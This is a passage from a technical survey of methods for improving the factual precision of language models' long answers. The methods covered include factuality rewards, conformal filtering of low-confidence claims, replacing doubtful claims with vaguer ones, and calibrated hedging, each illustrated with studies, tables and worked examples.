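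Wang and colleagues also tried two replacements for the density penalty. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims, and neither did Meta's judge. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests. Meta's detail term lowered precision by only about a point when the judge was also in place. One likely reason is that Meta counted only supported claims, while this reward counted every claim, true or false.

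### The checker as teacher and examiner

All these methods depend on automatic checkers, so a trained model may have partly learned which errors its checker misses, as with *ClaimDiff-RL*. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models inside VeriScore for training and testing, and a different judge for the win rate. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and search Google for evidence in the same way, so both may favor facts that are easy to find online.

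No human checked the trained model's facts. The paper explains that human verification costs an estimated $4 per answer. Checking 200 answers each from the original and trained models would therefore cost $1,600, which is modest for a project that used dozens of high-end processors. A sample of that size could show whether the 23-point gain in precision is roughly right.

Other studies have similar overlaps between training and testing. Li and colleagues used the same July 2025 copy of Wikipedia to verify claims in training and to run one of their tests. Wang and colleagues used the same judge for training and for their test of answers based on a document, but a different model with web search checked the two tests in the table above. Ryu and colleagues used a separate, stronger model for testing, but their training judge agreed only moderately with leading models about which sentences were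 necessary (a correlation of 0.53).

Luo and colleagues independently tested Meta's approach. They trained several models with a VeriScore reward, used GPT-5 as the checker in testing, and reported a joint score for precision and the number of supported claims. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta had used, improved from 61.5 to 68.0. Qwen3 14B improved only from 67.5 to 69.2, and Qwen3 8B and 4B got slightly worse. Llama therefore still improves when a different checker is used, but the approach doesn't reliably improve even other small models.

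These studies trained models with at most 32 billion parameters, which answered from memory or from a supplied document. Models that can search the web can also look up a claim they are unsure of before deciding whether to include it. Chen and colleagues suggest extending their reward to such models, which would then have to learn when a missing detail is worth a search.

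## Deleting the claims a model is least sure of

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and delete the doubtful claims from its answers. The hard part is choosing the confidence cut-off. Keeping only the claims that a model is at least 80% sure of makes sense if claims given 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time, but models' confidence is often much too high. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid this problem by setting the cut-off from a sample of answers that people have checked.

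### Finding the cut-off

A program splits each of these calibration answers into claims and gives every claim a confidence score. If only claims scoring above the cut-off stay in the answer, the lowest safe cut-off is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim, since anything lower would let that claim through. If an answer has no false claims, the lowest safe cut-off is zero.

Here are the lowest safe cut-offs for nine invented calibration answers, in order:

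| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest safe cut-off | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With n calibration answers and a permitted error rate of α, the method uses the cut-off at rank

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With nine answers and a permitted error rate of 20%, this is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest cut-off is 0.80, so the program deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.80 or less. This leaves three of the six claims in the stopping-threshold example, whose scores range from 0.98 down to 0.40.

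The method works because the new answer has its own unknown lowest safe cut-off. If all ten questions come from the same source in no particular order, this cut-off is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. Deleting at 0.80 removes all the new answer's false claims if its cut-off is among the lowest eight, which has a probability of 8/10.

This argument doesn't depend on what the scores mean. Random scores would also leave 80% of answers free of false claims, but only by deleting many more true claims. Better scores let the method keep more of the text.

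The number of calibration answers limits how low an error rate a developer can promise. With nine calibration answers and a 5% error rate, the formula gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine cut-offs, so the program has to delete everything.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, on average over questions like those used for calibration, at least 80% of filtered answers will contain no false claim. It doesn't mean that each answer has an 80% chance of being error-free. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are about famous people and the rest are about obscure ones. If 95% of the filtered answers about famous people are error-free but only 20% of those about obscure people are, the average is still 80%.

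The average is also over possible samples of calibration answers, so an unlucky sample can give a cut-off that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. The share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits, partly because the test halves were small.

The guarantee doesn't require the remaining text to be useful. Even an empty answer counts as correct, because it contains no false claims. Under the guarantee, an answer with one false claim also counts the same as an answer full of them, which suits a reader who would discard the whole answer over one mistake. For other readers, the stopping threshold is a better guide. If a false claim is three times as bad as a true claim is good, the threshold would keep the fourth claim in the example.

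A looser guarantee can limit the share of false claims instead. Such a guarantee is harder to prove, because deleting a true claim raises the share of false ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that limiting this share kept more of the true claims in medical answers than existing methods did.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions that people had typed into Google and 50 mathematics problems. They checked the claims themselves. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of those answers contained the claim.

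About a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Most biographies lost about half their claims, so the filter didn't reach its target by emptying a few of them. On the Google questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

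Filtering removed the birth date and three award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his career at The Globe and Mail, his books and his teaching. GPT-4 attached the name John Estes to four different people, and after filtering, the answer to a request about him covered only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes. That answer is correct but doesn't help someone who wanted one of the others.

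The method kept much less in later tests with stricter targets. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied it to models that decide whether to search Wikipedia again before answering. The table gives their results for a 95% target, with 60 questions per row.

| Model and question set | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support |
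|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers count as fully supported, including the empty ones. Of every 100 filtered answers, 83 are empty, about 15 contain only supported claims and about 2 contain an unsupported one. Before filtering, 65 of every 100 were fully supported. The filter leaves the reader with about 50 fewer good answers and about 33 fewer flawed ones, which is worthwhile only if a flawed answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a good one does good.

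The small calibration sets explain part of the loss. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target requires the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single false claim with a high score can cause every claim in most other answers to be deleted. The scores probably contribute too, because they measure how closely a claim resembles the passages the search found, and a sentence with the wrong date resembles the right passage almost as closely as one with the correct date. Each model also judged whether its own claims had support, so the percentages in the last column may be too high.

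A slightly lower target can preserve much more text. The 2026 paper *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B with a more rigid search procedure. At a 95% target, 4% to 31% of claims remained, compared with 20% to 60% at 90%.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) argues that ordinary factuality scores overstate the progress of such filters, because empty and noncommittal answers score well. It proposes also reporting how many answers still contain any information and how accurate those answers are. It found that filtering became unreliable when new questions differed from the calibration questions, or when the retrieved text included distracting passages. It also found that small models that judge whether a text implies a claim were better at scoring claims than large models rating their own confidence.

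### Guarantees for different kinds of question

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) address the problem of the obscure people by letting the cut-off vary with the question. If the questions fall into separate groups, this amounts to ranking the calibration answers within each group. If the groups overlap, they fit a formula that predicts the cut-off from features of the question and answer. For a 90% guarantee, the fitting penalizes a cut-off that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high, so the fitted cut-off is high enough for about 90% of the answers in every group.

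The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by how many visits each person's Wikipedia page received. With a single cut-off, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. The new method kept it close to the target in every group by deleting more from biographies of little-known people than from those of famous ones. But the confidence scores were poor at identifying false claims, so the researchers had to allow up to three false claims in each biography to keep a reasonable amount of text.

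Another of their changes lets the promised probability vary by question. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter had to delete nearly all of the answer to promise a 90% chance that it was free of error, but could keep nearly all of it at 63%. The system can therefore choose a probability for each question that preserves at least 70% of the claims in most answers, and report it to the reader. On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were right. This is more useful than an empty reply, but a reader told that an answer has a 63% chance of being free of error still doesn't know which part to doubt.

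Cherian and colleagues also improved the scores by combining four existing measures of confidence, with weights adjusted to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed 90% guarantee, the average share of claims kept on the medical questions rose from 24% to 39%.

The medical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer, and language models had written many of those answers. The guarantee therefore covers whether GPT-3.5 Turbo rated a claim as matching the reference, not whether the claim is medically correct.

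### Keeping the steps of an argument together

Deletion can also leave an argument incomplete. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of i, the square root of −1. It worked out two correctly but got the third wrong, and so reached the wrong total. Deleting the false statements leaves two correct steps but no answer.

Sometimes the steps that remain after a deletion no longer make sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a line through the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q). The model calculates the slope as −3/2 from one pair of points and −9/(p − 2) from another, then sets the two equal and solves for p. The ordinary filter deleted the second slope but kept the step that sets "these" equal, so the reader saw only one slope.

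To prevent this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps rely on which. For every possible cut-off, a program deletes the low-scoring steps and then any step that relied on them. The researchers calibrate on the resulting versions, counting a version as correct only if each step follows from the question, accepted knowledge and the steps before it. Running an ordinary filter first and then removing the steps left without support would delete more than the requested error rate requires.

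On the mathematics problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, the new filter kept close to 80% of the steps when the correctness target was 90%, and nearly 90% of them when it was 85%. But at the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs included a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. The rest were sound partial solutions.

A partial solution can still help the model. GPT initially got 28% of the problems wrong. When it filled in the gaps that the coherent filter, set to a 95% target, had left in its work, its error rate fell to 10%. With the ordinary filter, the rate fell only to 26%.

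The approach depends on a reliable graph, and GPT-4o had difficulty producing one for long solutions. For biographies, its graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, since someone's birthplace doesn't follow from their career. The ordinary filter is better suited to biographies.

### Teaching a model to leave claims out

Filtering adds work to every answer, because a model has to split the text, score the claims and put the remaining ones back together. Gong and colleagues tried to train a model to make the deletions itself. In their method, Factuality-Controlled Generation, the user specifies a level of factuality with the question, and the model should include as much information as it can while meeting that level.

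The researchers made their own training examples because no suitable ones existed. Mistral 7B wrote a biography of each of 500 people, and GPT-4 split each biography into claims. Mistral then classified each claim as true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence in the claim. A program deleted claims, starting with the least confident, until the share of remaining claims supported by Wikipedia reached the requested level. GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where possible.

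Suppose a biography has ten claims. From least to most confident, they are false, false, true, false, true, true, false, true, true and true. To reach 80% accuracy, the program deletes the first four, which leaves five true claims out of six. To reach 90%, it has to delete everything up to and including the false claim in seventh place. That leaves three true claims, which also meet the 100% level. If the most confident claim is false, deletion can't reach 100%, and the program makes no example for that level.

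Gong and colleagues used levels from 10% to 100%, which gave up to ten versions of each biography and a total of 3,302 training examples. They trained Mistral on these examples, then tested it on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows the share of biographies that reached each level.

| | 80% supported | 90% supported | 100% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for a level | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
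| Request without training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Request after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped most at the strictest level, but more than three-quarters of the biographies at that level still contained at least one unsupported claim. At the 80% level, the gain over making no request was about five biographies, which could easily be due to chance.

Strangely, the trained model is more likely to meet the 80% standard when asked for 100% support than when asked for 80%. Asking for 100% meets it at least 23.6% of the time, since a fully supported biography also meets the 80% standard, compared with only 18.7% when asking for 80%. Someone who wants 80% of the claims to be right is therefore better off asking for 100%, although the biography will probably contain less detail.

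The prompt and the training target differ, which may cause confusion. The prompt asks for information the model is, say, 80% confident in, which suggests that each claim should meet that threshold. In the training examples, 80% of the claims in the whole biography are correct, so a biography can include individual claims that fall below the threshold.

The paper also defines informativeness in two ways. Its introduction uses the number of supported claims divided by the answer's length, while its measurement section counts all claims, correct or not. A 100-word answer with eight supported claims out of ten is more informative by the first definition than a 200-word answer with ten out of ten, but the two are equal by the second. Gong and colleagues report that training gave more information at the same level of factuality, but under the second definition some of that information could be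 false.

### Sorting claims before writing the answer

Two methods from 2026 have the model judge its claims while it reasons, so that it can leave the doubtful ones out of the answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces one of them, CURE. The model thinks about the question, lists every claim it might make and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. It then writes an answer from the claims it rated at least 0.8 and shows the rating beside each one.

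The researchers demonstrated the format with an example about the violence that preceded Chicago's Haymarket Riot of 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators at a factory has a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed several has a confidence of 0.95, so the answer includes only the vaguer claim.

Training begins with about 3,000 examples in this format. A checker searches the web for evidence on each claim, and a larger model corrects the stated confidence to match that evidence. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning. The calibration stage uses preference pairs that contain the same claims with different confidences, so the model can do better only by judging its claims more accurately.

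The last stage rewards the model for making true claims:

reward = sum over all claims of (1 if the claim is true, otherwise 0) − 0.6

A true claim therefore adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so listing a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's probability of being true is above 0.6. The threshold for including a claim in the answer is stricter, at 0.8, and a developer can change it without retraining the model. During this stage, the reward affects only the words of the claims, not the confidence scores, to keep the earlier calibration intact.

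The table shows the share of claims with support for Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance as a comparison.

| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| CURE, before the calibration stage | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| CURE, after the calibration stage | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| CURE, after the last stage | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

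Most of the gain on biographies came from the calibration stage, which doesn't directly teach the model new facts. Better confidence scores probably allowed the 0.8 cut-off to remove more false claims. But the scores are still weak. When Liu and Wang compared a true claim with a false one, the true claim had the higher confidence only about 67% of the time. Even after all the training, only 24.6% of the biography claims from a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, were right.

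Liu and Wang also trained accuracy and calibration together, with a reward for each true claim and each accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar reward for short answers. With long answers, about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. As the model's claims improved, high confidence was usually right, and the difference in reward between two long answers depended mostly on which claims they contained. Joint training still reached 83.9% accuracy on FactBench, almost the same as CURE, so CURE's separate stages mainly help with the confidence scores.

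It is harder to tell how much true detail CURE gives up. Liu and Wang plot accuracy against coverage and find that CURE beats both the original model and Meta's reward at every workable setting. But the accuracy comes from the three tests in the table and the coverage from a fourth, so the two aren't measured on the same answers. Liu and Wang also dropped questions for which the model repeatedly failed to follow the format, and those may have been harder than average.

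### Marking whole steps as reliable or unreliable

The other method, calibration-aware generation, evaluates steps of reasoning instead of single claims. To make the training data, Luo and colleagues had a model reason through and answer 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum. The same kind of web-based checker calculated the share of supported claims in each step, and a program labeled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that depended on an unreliable step, without adding information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%.

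The model learns to produce the labels and the more cautious answer in one pass. These are the averages over five tests after this training. Coverage here is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%.

| | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1% → 64.1% | 75.0% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
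| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

The smaller Qwen models regained some of their lost coverage after a further round of training, in which they learned from the 14-billion-parameter model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, coverage rose to 76.8% but precision fell to 69.7%.

The maximum on coverage may hide some lost detail, since an answer with twice the expected number of supported claims could lose half of them and still have 100% coverage. Without the maximum, the table's figures for Qwen3 8B would imply only about 22% fewer claims, yet Luo and colleagues report that its answers became 63% shorter. Either much of the deleted text contained no factual claims, or the model dropped many true claims that the measure doesn't count.

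Two experiments suggest that the labels affect the answer. The model wrote longer answers when the researchers switched labels from unreliable to reliable, and shorter ones when they did the reverse. They also trained Qwen3 14B on the rewritten answers without any labels. Its joint score for precision and coverage rose from 67.5 to 69.7, compared with 73.1 when it learned the labels too. So a sizable part of the benefit comes from imitating more cautious answers.

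The best results came from labeling a step reliable if at least 40% to 50% of its claims had support. This threshold is lenient because the researchers chose it by the joint score, which penalizes omissions as well as errors. Developers of a legal assistant would want a higher threshold, but they would have to relabel the data and retrain the model to get it. With CURE, they could change the cut-off at any time.

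However, calibration-aware generation takes less computation to use than CURE, which has to write out its claims and then compose an answer from them in a separate step. Luo and colleagues' models took 21% to 37% less time per answer than the original models, mostly because the answers were shorter. Both methods take a lot of resources to train, because they need web searches to check claims and a larger model to correct confidences or rewrite answers.

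Neither method gives the model facts it lacks. On biographies, calibration-aware training raised Qwen3 14B's joint score from 43.5 to 54.7. Giving the original model retrieved documents raised the score to 87.6, and using both raised it to 89.9. When a model can look up a doubtful claim, doing so will often be better than deleting it.

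## Making doubtful claims vaguer or hedging them

When a filter deletes a doubtful birth date, the reader also loses the decade, which the model may be able to give reliably. People who are unsure of a number usually give a range instead. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked participants to rank such estimates and found that they traded accuracy against informativeness. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one example, in which participants compared two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". After learning that the answer was 159, 90% still preferred the narrow range, which did not include it.

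That choice is more reasonable than it sounds, because the midpoint of the narrow range (145) is 14 away from the answer, while the midpoint of the wide range (175) is 16 away.

In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people to give their own ranges for the answers to 42 questions, each wide enough that they were 95% sure it contained the answer. Only 43% of the ranges did. The typical participant's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States, widened that much around its midpoint, would run from below zero to 740 million. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people avoid such wide ranges because listeners find them useless. Listeners also notice a vague answer at once but may discover a wrong one much later, if ever, and much the same is true of raters in preference training.

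In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008), 24 students answered questions with ranges of any width they chose, aiming to be as helpful as possible to a friend. They were right on 63% of moderately hard questions but only 37% of very hard ones, although they could have given wider ranges. Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people want an answer to be both informative enough and likely enough to be right, and that when they know too little for both, they often give an informative answer that is less likely to be right. Overconfidence probably contributed too. When the researchers fixed the width of the ranges, the students were 58% confident in their answers to the very hard questions and right 25% of the time.

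The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern defend narrow guesses as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and informativeness. Their defence works best when the listener knows the answer is a guess.

### One birth date in three versions

Suppose a model is 60% sure that someone was born in March 1942 and 95% sure that they were born in the 1940s. Suppose also that the reader gains 1 point from the correct month or a third of a point from the correct decade, and loses 3 points from any false claim.

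| Treatment | Text | Chance that the stated date is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "born in March 1942" | 40% | −0.60 |
| Deleted | nothing | – | 0 |
| Less specific | "born in the 1940s" | 5% | +0.17 |
| Hedged | "probably born in March 1942" | 40% | depends on the reader |

If a model is unsure whether someone was born in March 1942, leaving out the date avoids a possible error but gives the reader no idea of the person's generation. "Born in the 1940s" indicates the generation and is rarely wrong, but it omits the model's best guess. "Probably born in March 1942" includes that guess and marks it as doubtful, so a reader can start an archive search there but knows to check the date before ordering a gravestone. However, readers may misjudge what "probably" means or copy the date without it.

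The hedge also leaves out information the model has about the alternatives. A reader who sees "probably born in March 1942" can't tell whether the likely alternative is April 1942 or 1931.

The stopping rule also applies to vaguer claims, but a vaguer claim has a higher threshold because it is worth less when true. The threshold for the decade is 3 / (1/3 + 3) = 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the month. If the penalty for an error were 9 points, the threshold for the decade would be 0.96, and deleting the date altogether would be better.

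### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this kind of replacement selective abstraction. In one of their examples, from February 2023, Google's Bard chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was wrong by nearly two decades, but it would have been true without the words "very first". Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention.

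In this method, a model writes an answer, splits it into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim, and rates those as well. A program selects the most specific version that meets the threshold, and the model joins the selected versions into a new text. For the birth date, the series might run from "in March 1942" (0.60) through "in 1942" (0.75) and "in the early 1940s" (0.88) to "in the 1940s" (0.95). A threshold of 0.85 would select "in the early 1940s", and a threshold of 0.90 would select "in the 1940s".

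Goren and colleagues evaluate the result with two measures:

risk = 1 − supported claims / all claims

coverage = information in the new answer / information in the original answer

Risk is therefore one minus precision. To calculate coverage, they need a number for how much information each claim carries, and they base it on how many things of the same kind fit the claim:

information = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(total number)

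Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. Making a date vaguer loses more. If the database had 1.2 million people born in the 1940s, spread evenly over the months, 10,000 would be born in March 1942. The month would score 0.44 and the decade 0.14, so the decade would keep about a third of the information.

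This measures how rare a property is, which can differ from how useful it is. Someone's profession may matter more to a reader than their birth month, even if it rules out fewer people. Coverage also falls when the method removes a false detail, although the reader loses nothing.

The researchers tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They varied the threshold, plotted risk against coverage, and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area is better. Replacing doubtful claims instead of deleting them reduced the area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

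Part of this advantage comes from measuring risk as the share of claims that are false. Suppose a model is sure of four claims, one of which is false, and unsure of six others. Deleting the six leaves one error in four claims, a risk of 25%. Replacing them with six true but vaguer claims leaves one error in ten, a risk of 10%. The reader gets the same false claim either way, because both methods change only the claims the model is unsure of.

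Letting the model be vague also matters more than having it produce an ordered series of versions. A simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim without producing the series, came within 7% of the full method on biographies and 8% on LongFact, on average. Asking a model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty as it wrote worked less well, with risk 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact at the same coverage.

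Human and AI judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though the strength of this preference depended on the model. Goren and colleagues use a set of checked answers to choose a threshold for a target level of risk, much as the conformal filters do.

### Matching detail to the evidence

Models that search for information can check each claim against what they found instead of relying on their own confidence. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps each claim, replaces it with one vaguer version, or omits it. A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports the precise and vague versions, and each version has its own threshold.

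Their utility score gives 1 point for a supported precise claim, 0.6 for a supported vague one, 0 for an omission and −1 for any unsupported claim. If the precise version has probability p of being supported and the vague version has probability q, the vague one has the higher expected score when

1.6q − 1 > 2p − 1

which simplifies to p < 0.8q. With q at 0.95, the birth date should become a decade whenever the model's confidence in the month is below 0.76.

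The main test used the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions. "Detail kept" counts each vague claim as 0.6 of a precise one.

| Treatment | Claims left | Precision | Detail kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
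| Vaguer claims, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Vaguer claims, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

The gain over deletion is small because the best method rarely made a claim vaguer. Judging by the totals, it did so for about 260 claims, or 2%, and kept almost as many precise claims as deletion did. If both methods kept the same precise claims, about 94% of the vaguer ones had support. Adding the vaguer claims was worthwhile if the harm from an error is less than about nine times the benefit of a precise true claim.

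With fixed thresholds, the program made about 2,100 claims vaguer, which was barely better than leaving the answers alone. Many of those claims must have been well supported in their precise form. Huang and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on separate questions, choosing the pair with the highest utility among those that kept the estimated share of unsupported claims safely below 10%.

Calibration had a similar effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On 140 test questions, it raised the detail kept in GPT-5.4's answers from 62.1% to 90.0%, while precision fell only from 98.3% to 97.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, detail rose from 71.9% to 94.8% and precision fell from 99.4% to 99.0%. The HotpotQA results don't include deletion, so they support calibrating the thresholds but can't show that making claims vaguer is better than deleting them.

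Huang and colleagues warn that developers could use vagueness to make a weak system look trustworthy. A system that knows little could answer every question with safe generalities and reach 100% precision. Its utility score would be at most 0.6, well below the 0.846 of GPT-5.4's unedited answers, but a buyer who saw only the precision figures would choose the weak system. The researchers therefore recommend reporting precision together with how much detail remains and how much of it is supported. Precision alone would not show how little a reader learns from a claim like "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence", which appears in the biographies produced after training on a model's own beliefs.

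### Whether a vague claim expresses doubt

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat vagueness and uncertainty as two forms of the same thing. They borrow from philosophy the idea that a claim picks out the possible worlds in which it is true. "Born in March 1942" picks out a small set of worlds, "born in the 1940s" picks out a larger set that contains the first, and abstaining rules out no worlds. On this view, an unsure speaker can make a vaguer claim, which is true in more worlds, instead of adding "probably".

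In practice, they sample 100 answers to a question from Llama 3 8B and merge those that mean the same. They start with the most common answer and add similar ones until the group covers a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits the answers in the group and excludes the rest. To find how large the share must be for a given accuracy, they use questions with known answers and a method related to the conformal procedure.

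On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the range that the method guaranteed. Jiang and colleagues report that their small model was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But the comparison favors their model, because they changed the grading to accept answers less specific than the reference, whereas GPT-4o's 38.2% came from the original grading. Simply asking Llama to be less specific worked badly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

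A vague claim can show that a model is uncertain, but it doesn't distinguish between the possibilities it allows. From "born in the 1940s", a reader may infer that the model is unsure of the month, as Grice's traveller inferred that B didn't know the town. But the reader can't tell that the model gives March 1942 a higher probability than the decade's other 119 months combined.

Vagueness also works poorly when the likely answers are far apart. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2016 or 2019. Their method groups 2019 with 2020 first because the two dates are closer, even if 2016 is a more common answer than 2019. Suppose the model gives 2020 in 60% of samples, 2016 in 30% and 2019 in 10%. "In 2019 or 2020" covers 70% of its answers, while "2020, or possibly 2016" covers 90% and also shows that 2020 is the more likely date.

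The formal theory allows for this difference by assigning a different set of worlds to each level of confidence. A full account of a model's uncertainty needs all of these sets, and a single vague claim gives only one. "Born in the 1940s, probably in March 1942" gives two, and would often be the best sentence to write.

In practice, a rewritten claim may not be a vaguer version of the original. The researchers trained Llama to rewrite claims for a requested level of confidence. For a man born on 8 May 1994, the trained model kept the full date at the lowest level and gave only the year at a higher one. At a still higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". This contains almost no information, and it doesn't follow from the original date.

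Vague claims are easier to store in a database than hedged ones. A program can record "1940s" as a birth decade, but may have no way to record "I think". Jiang and colleagues also point out that readers can't be sure what probability "likely" stands for.

### Hedges that help readers make forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses unclear hedges by judging a model's text by its readers' probability estimates. After reading the text, someone estimates the probability of each possible answer to a related question. The text is linguistically calibrated if those estimates are calibrated.

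In the first of two training stages, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model combined them into a summary that stated its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary gave Alt-J as very likely and Blur as a slight possibility. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.

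The second stage used reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a model acting as the reader used it to forecast the answer to a trivia question. The reward was

log(probability that the reader gave to the correct answer)

This reward is highest, on average, when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose that there are two possible birth dates and the model's favorite is right 60% of the time. If the text leads the reader to 60% confidence in it, the expected reward is

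0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67

Wording that leads the reader to 95% confidence lowers the expected reward to −1.23. Vague wording that leaves the reader at 50% gives −0.69, so false confidence lowers the reward much more than slight underconfidence does.

Readers of the trained model's text were better calibrated than readers of text from a model trained only for correctness, and accuracy was at least as high. This was true for both human and simulated readers, and with simulated readers it carried over to scientific questions and biographies. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results don't show how people combine hedged text with their own knowledge.

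For example, a model's biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren" and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so the hedge warned readers that the birthplace was uncertain but still suggested two wrong countries.

Training a model to hedge also made some of its claims vaguer. When writing biographies, even the first-stage model was more accurate than the one trained for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first-stage model's larger share of less precise claims.

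### Choosing a hedge by how it sounds

The model that Band and colleagues trained chose its own wording, but a developer can instead pick phrases from a list that gives the confidence each one conveys. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its list on an analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected human confidence ratings for many hedges and built a tool that converts a hedge into a score.

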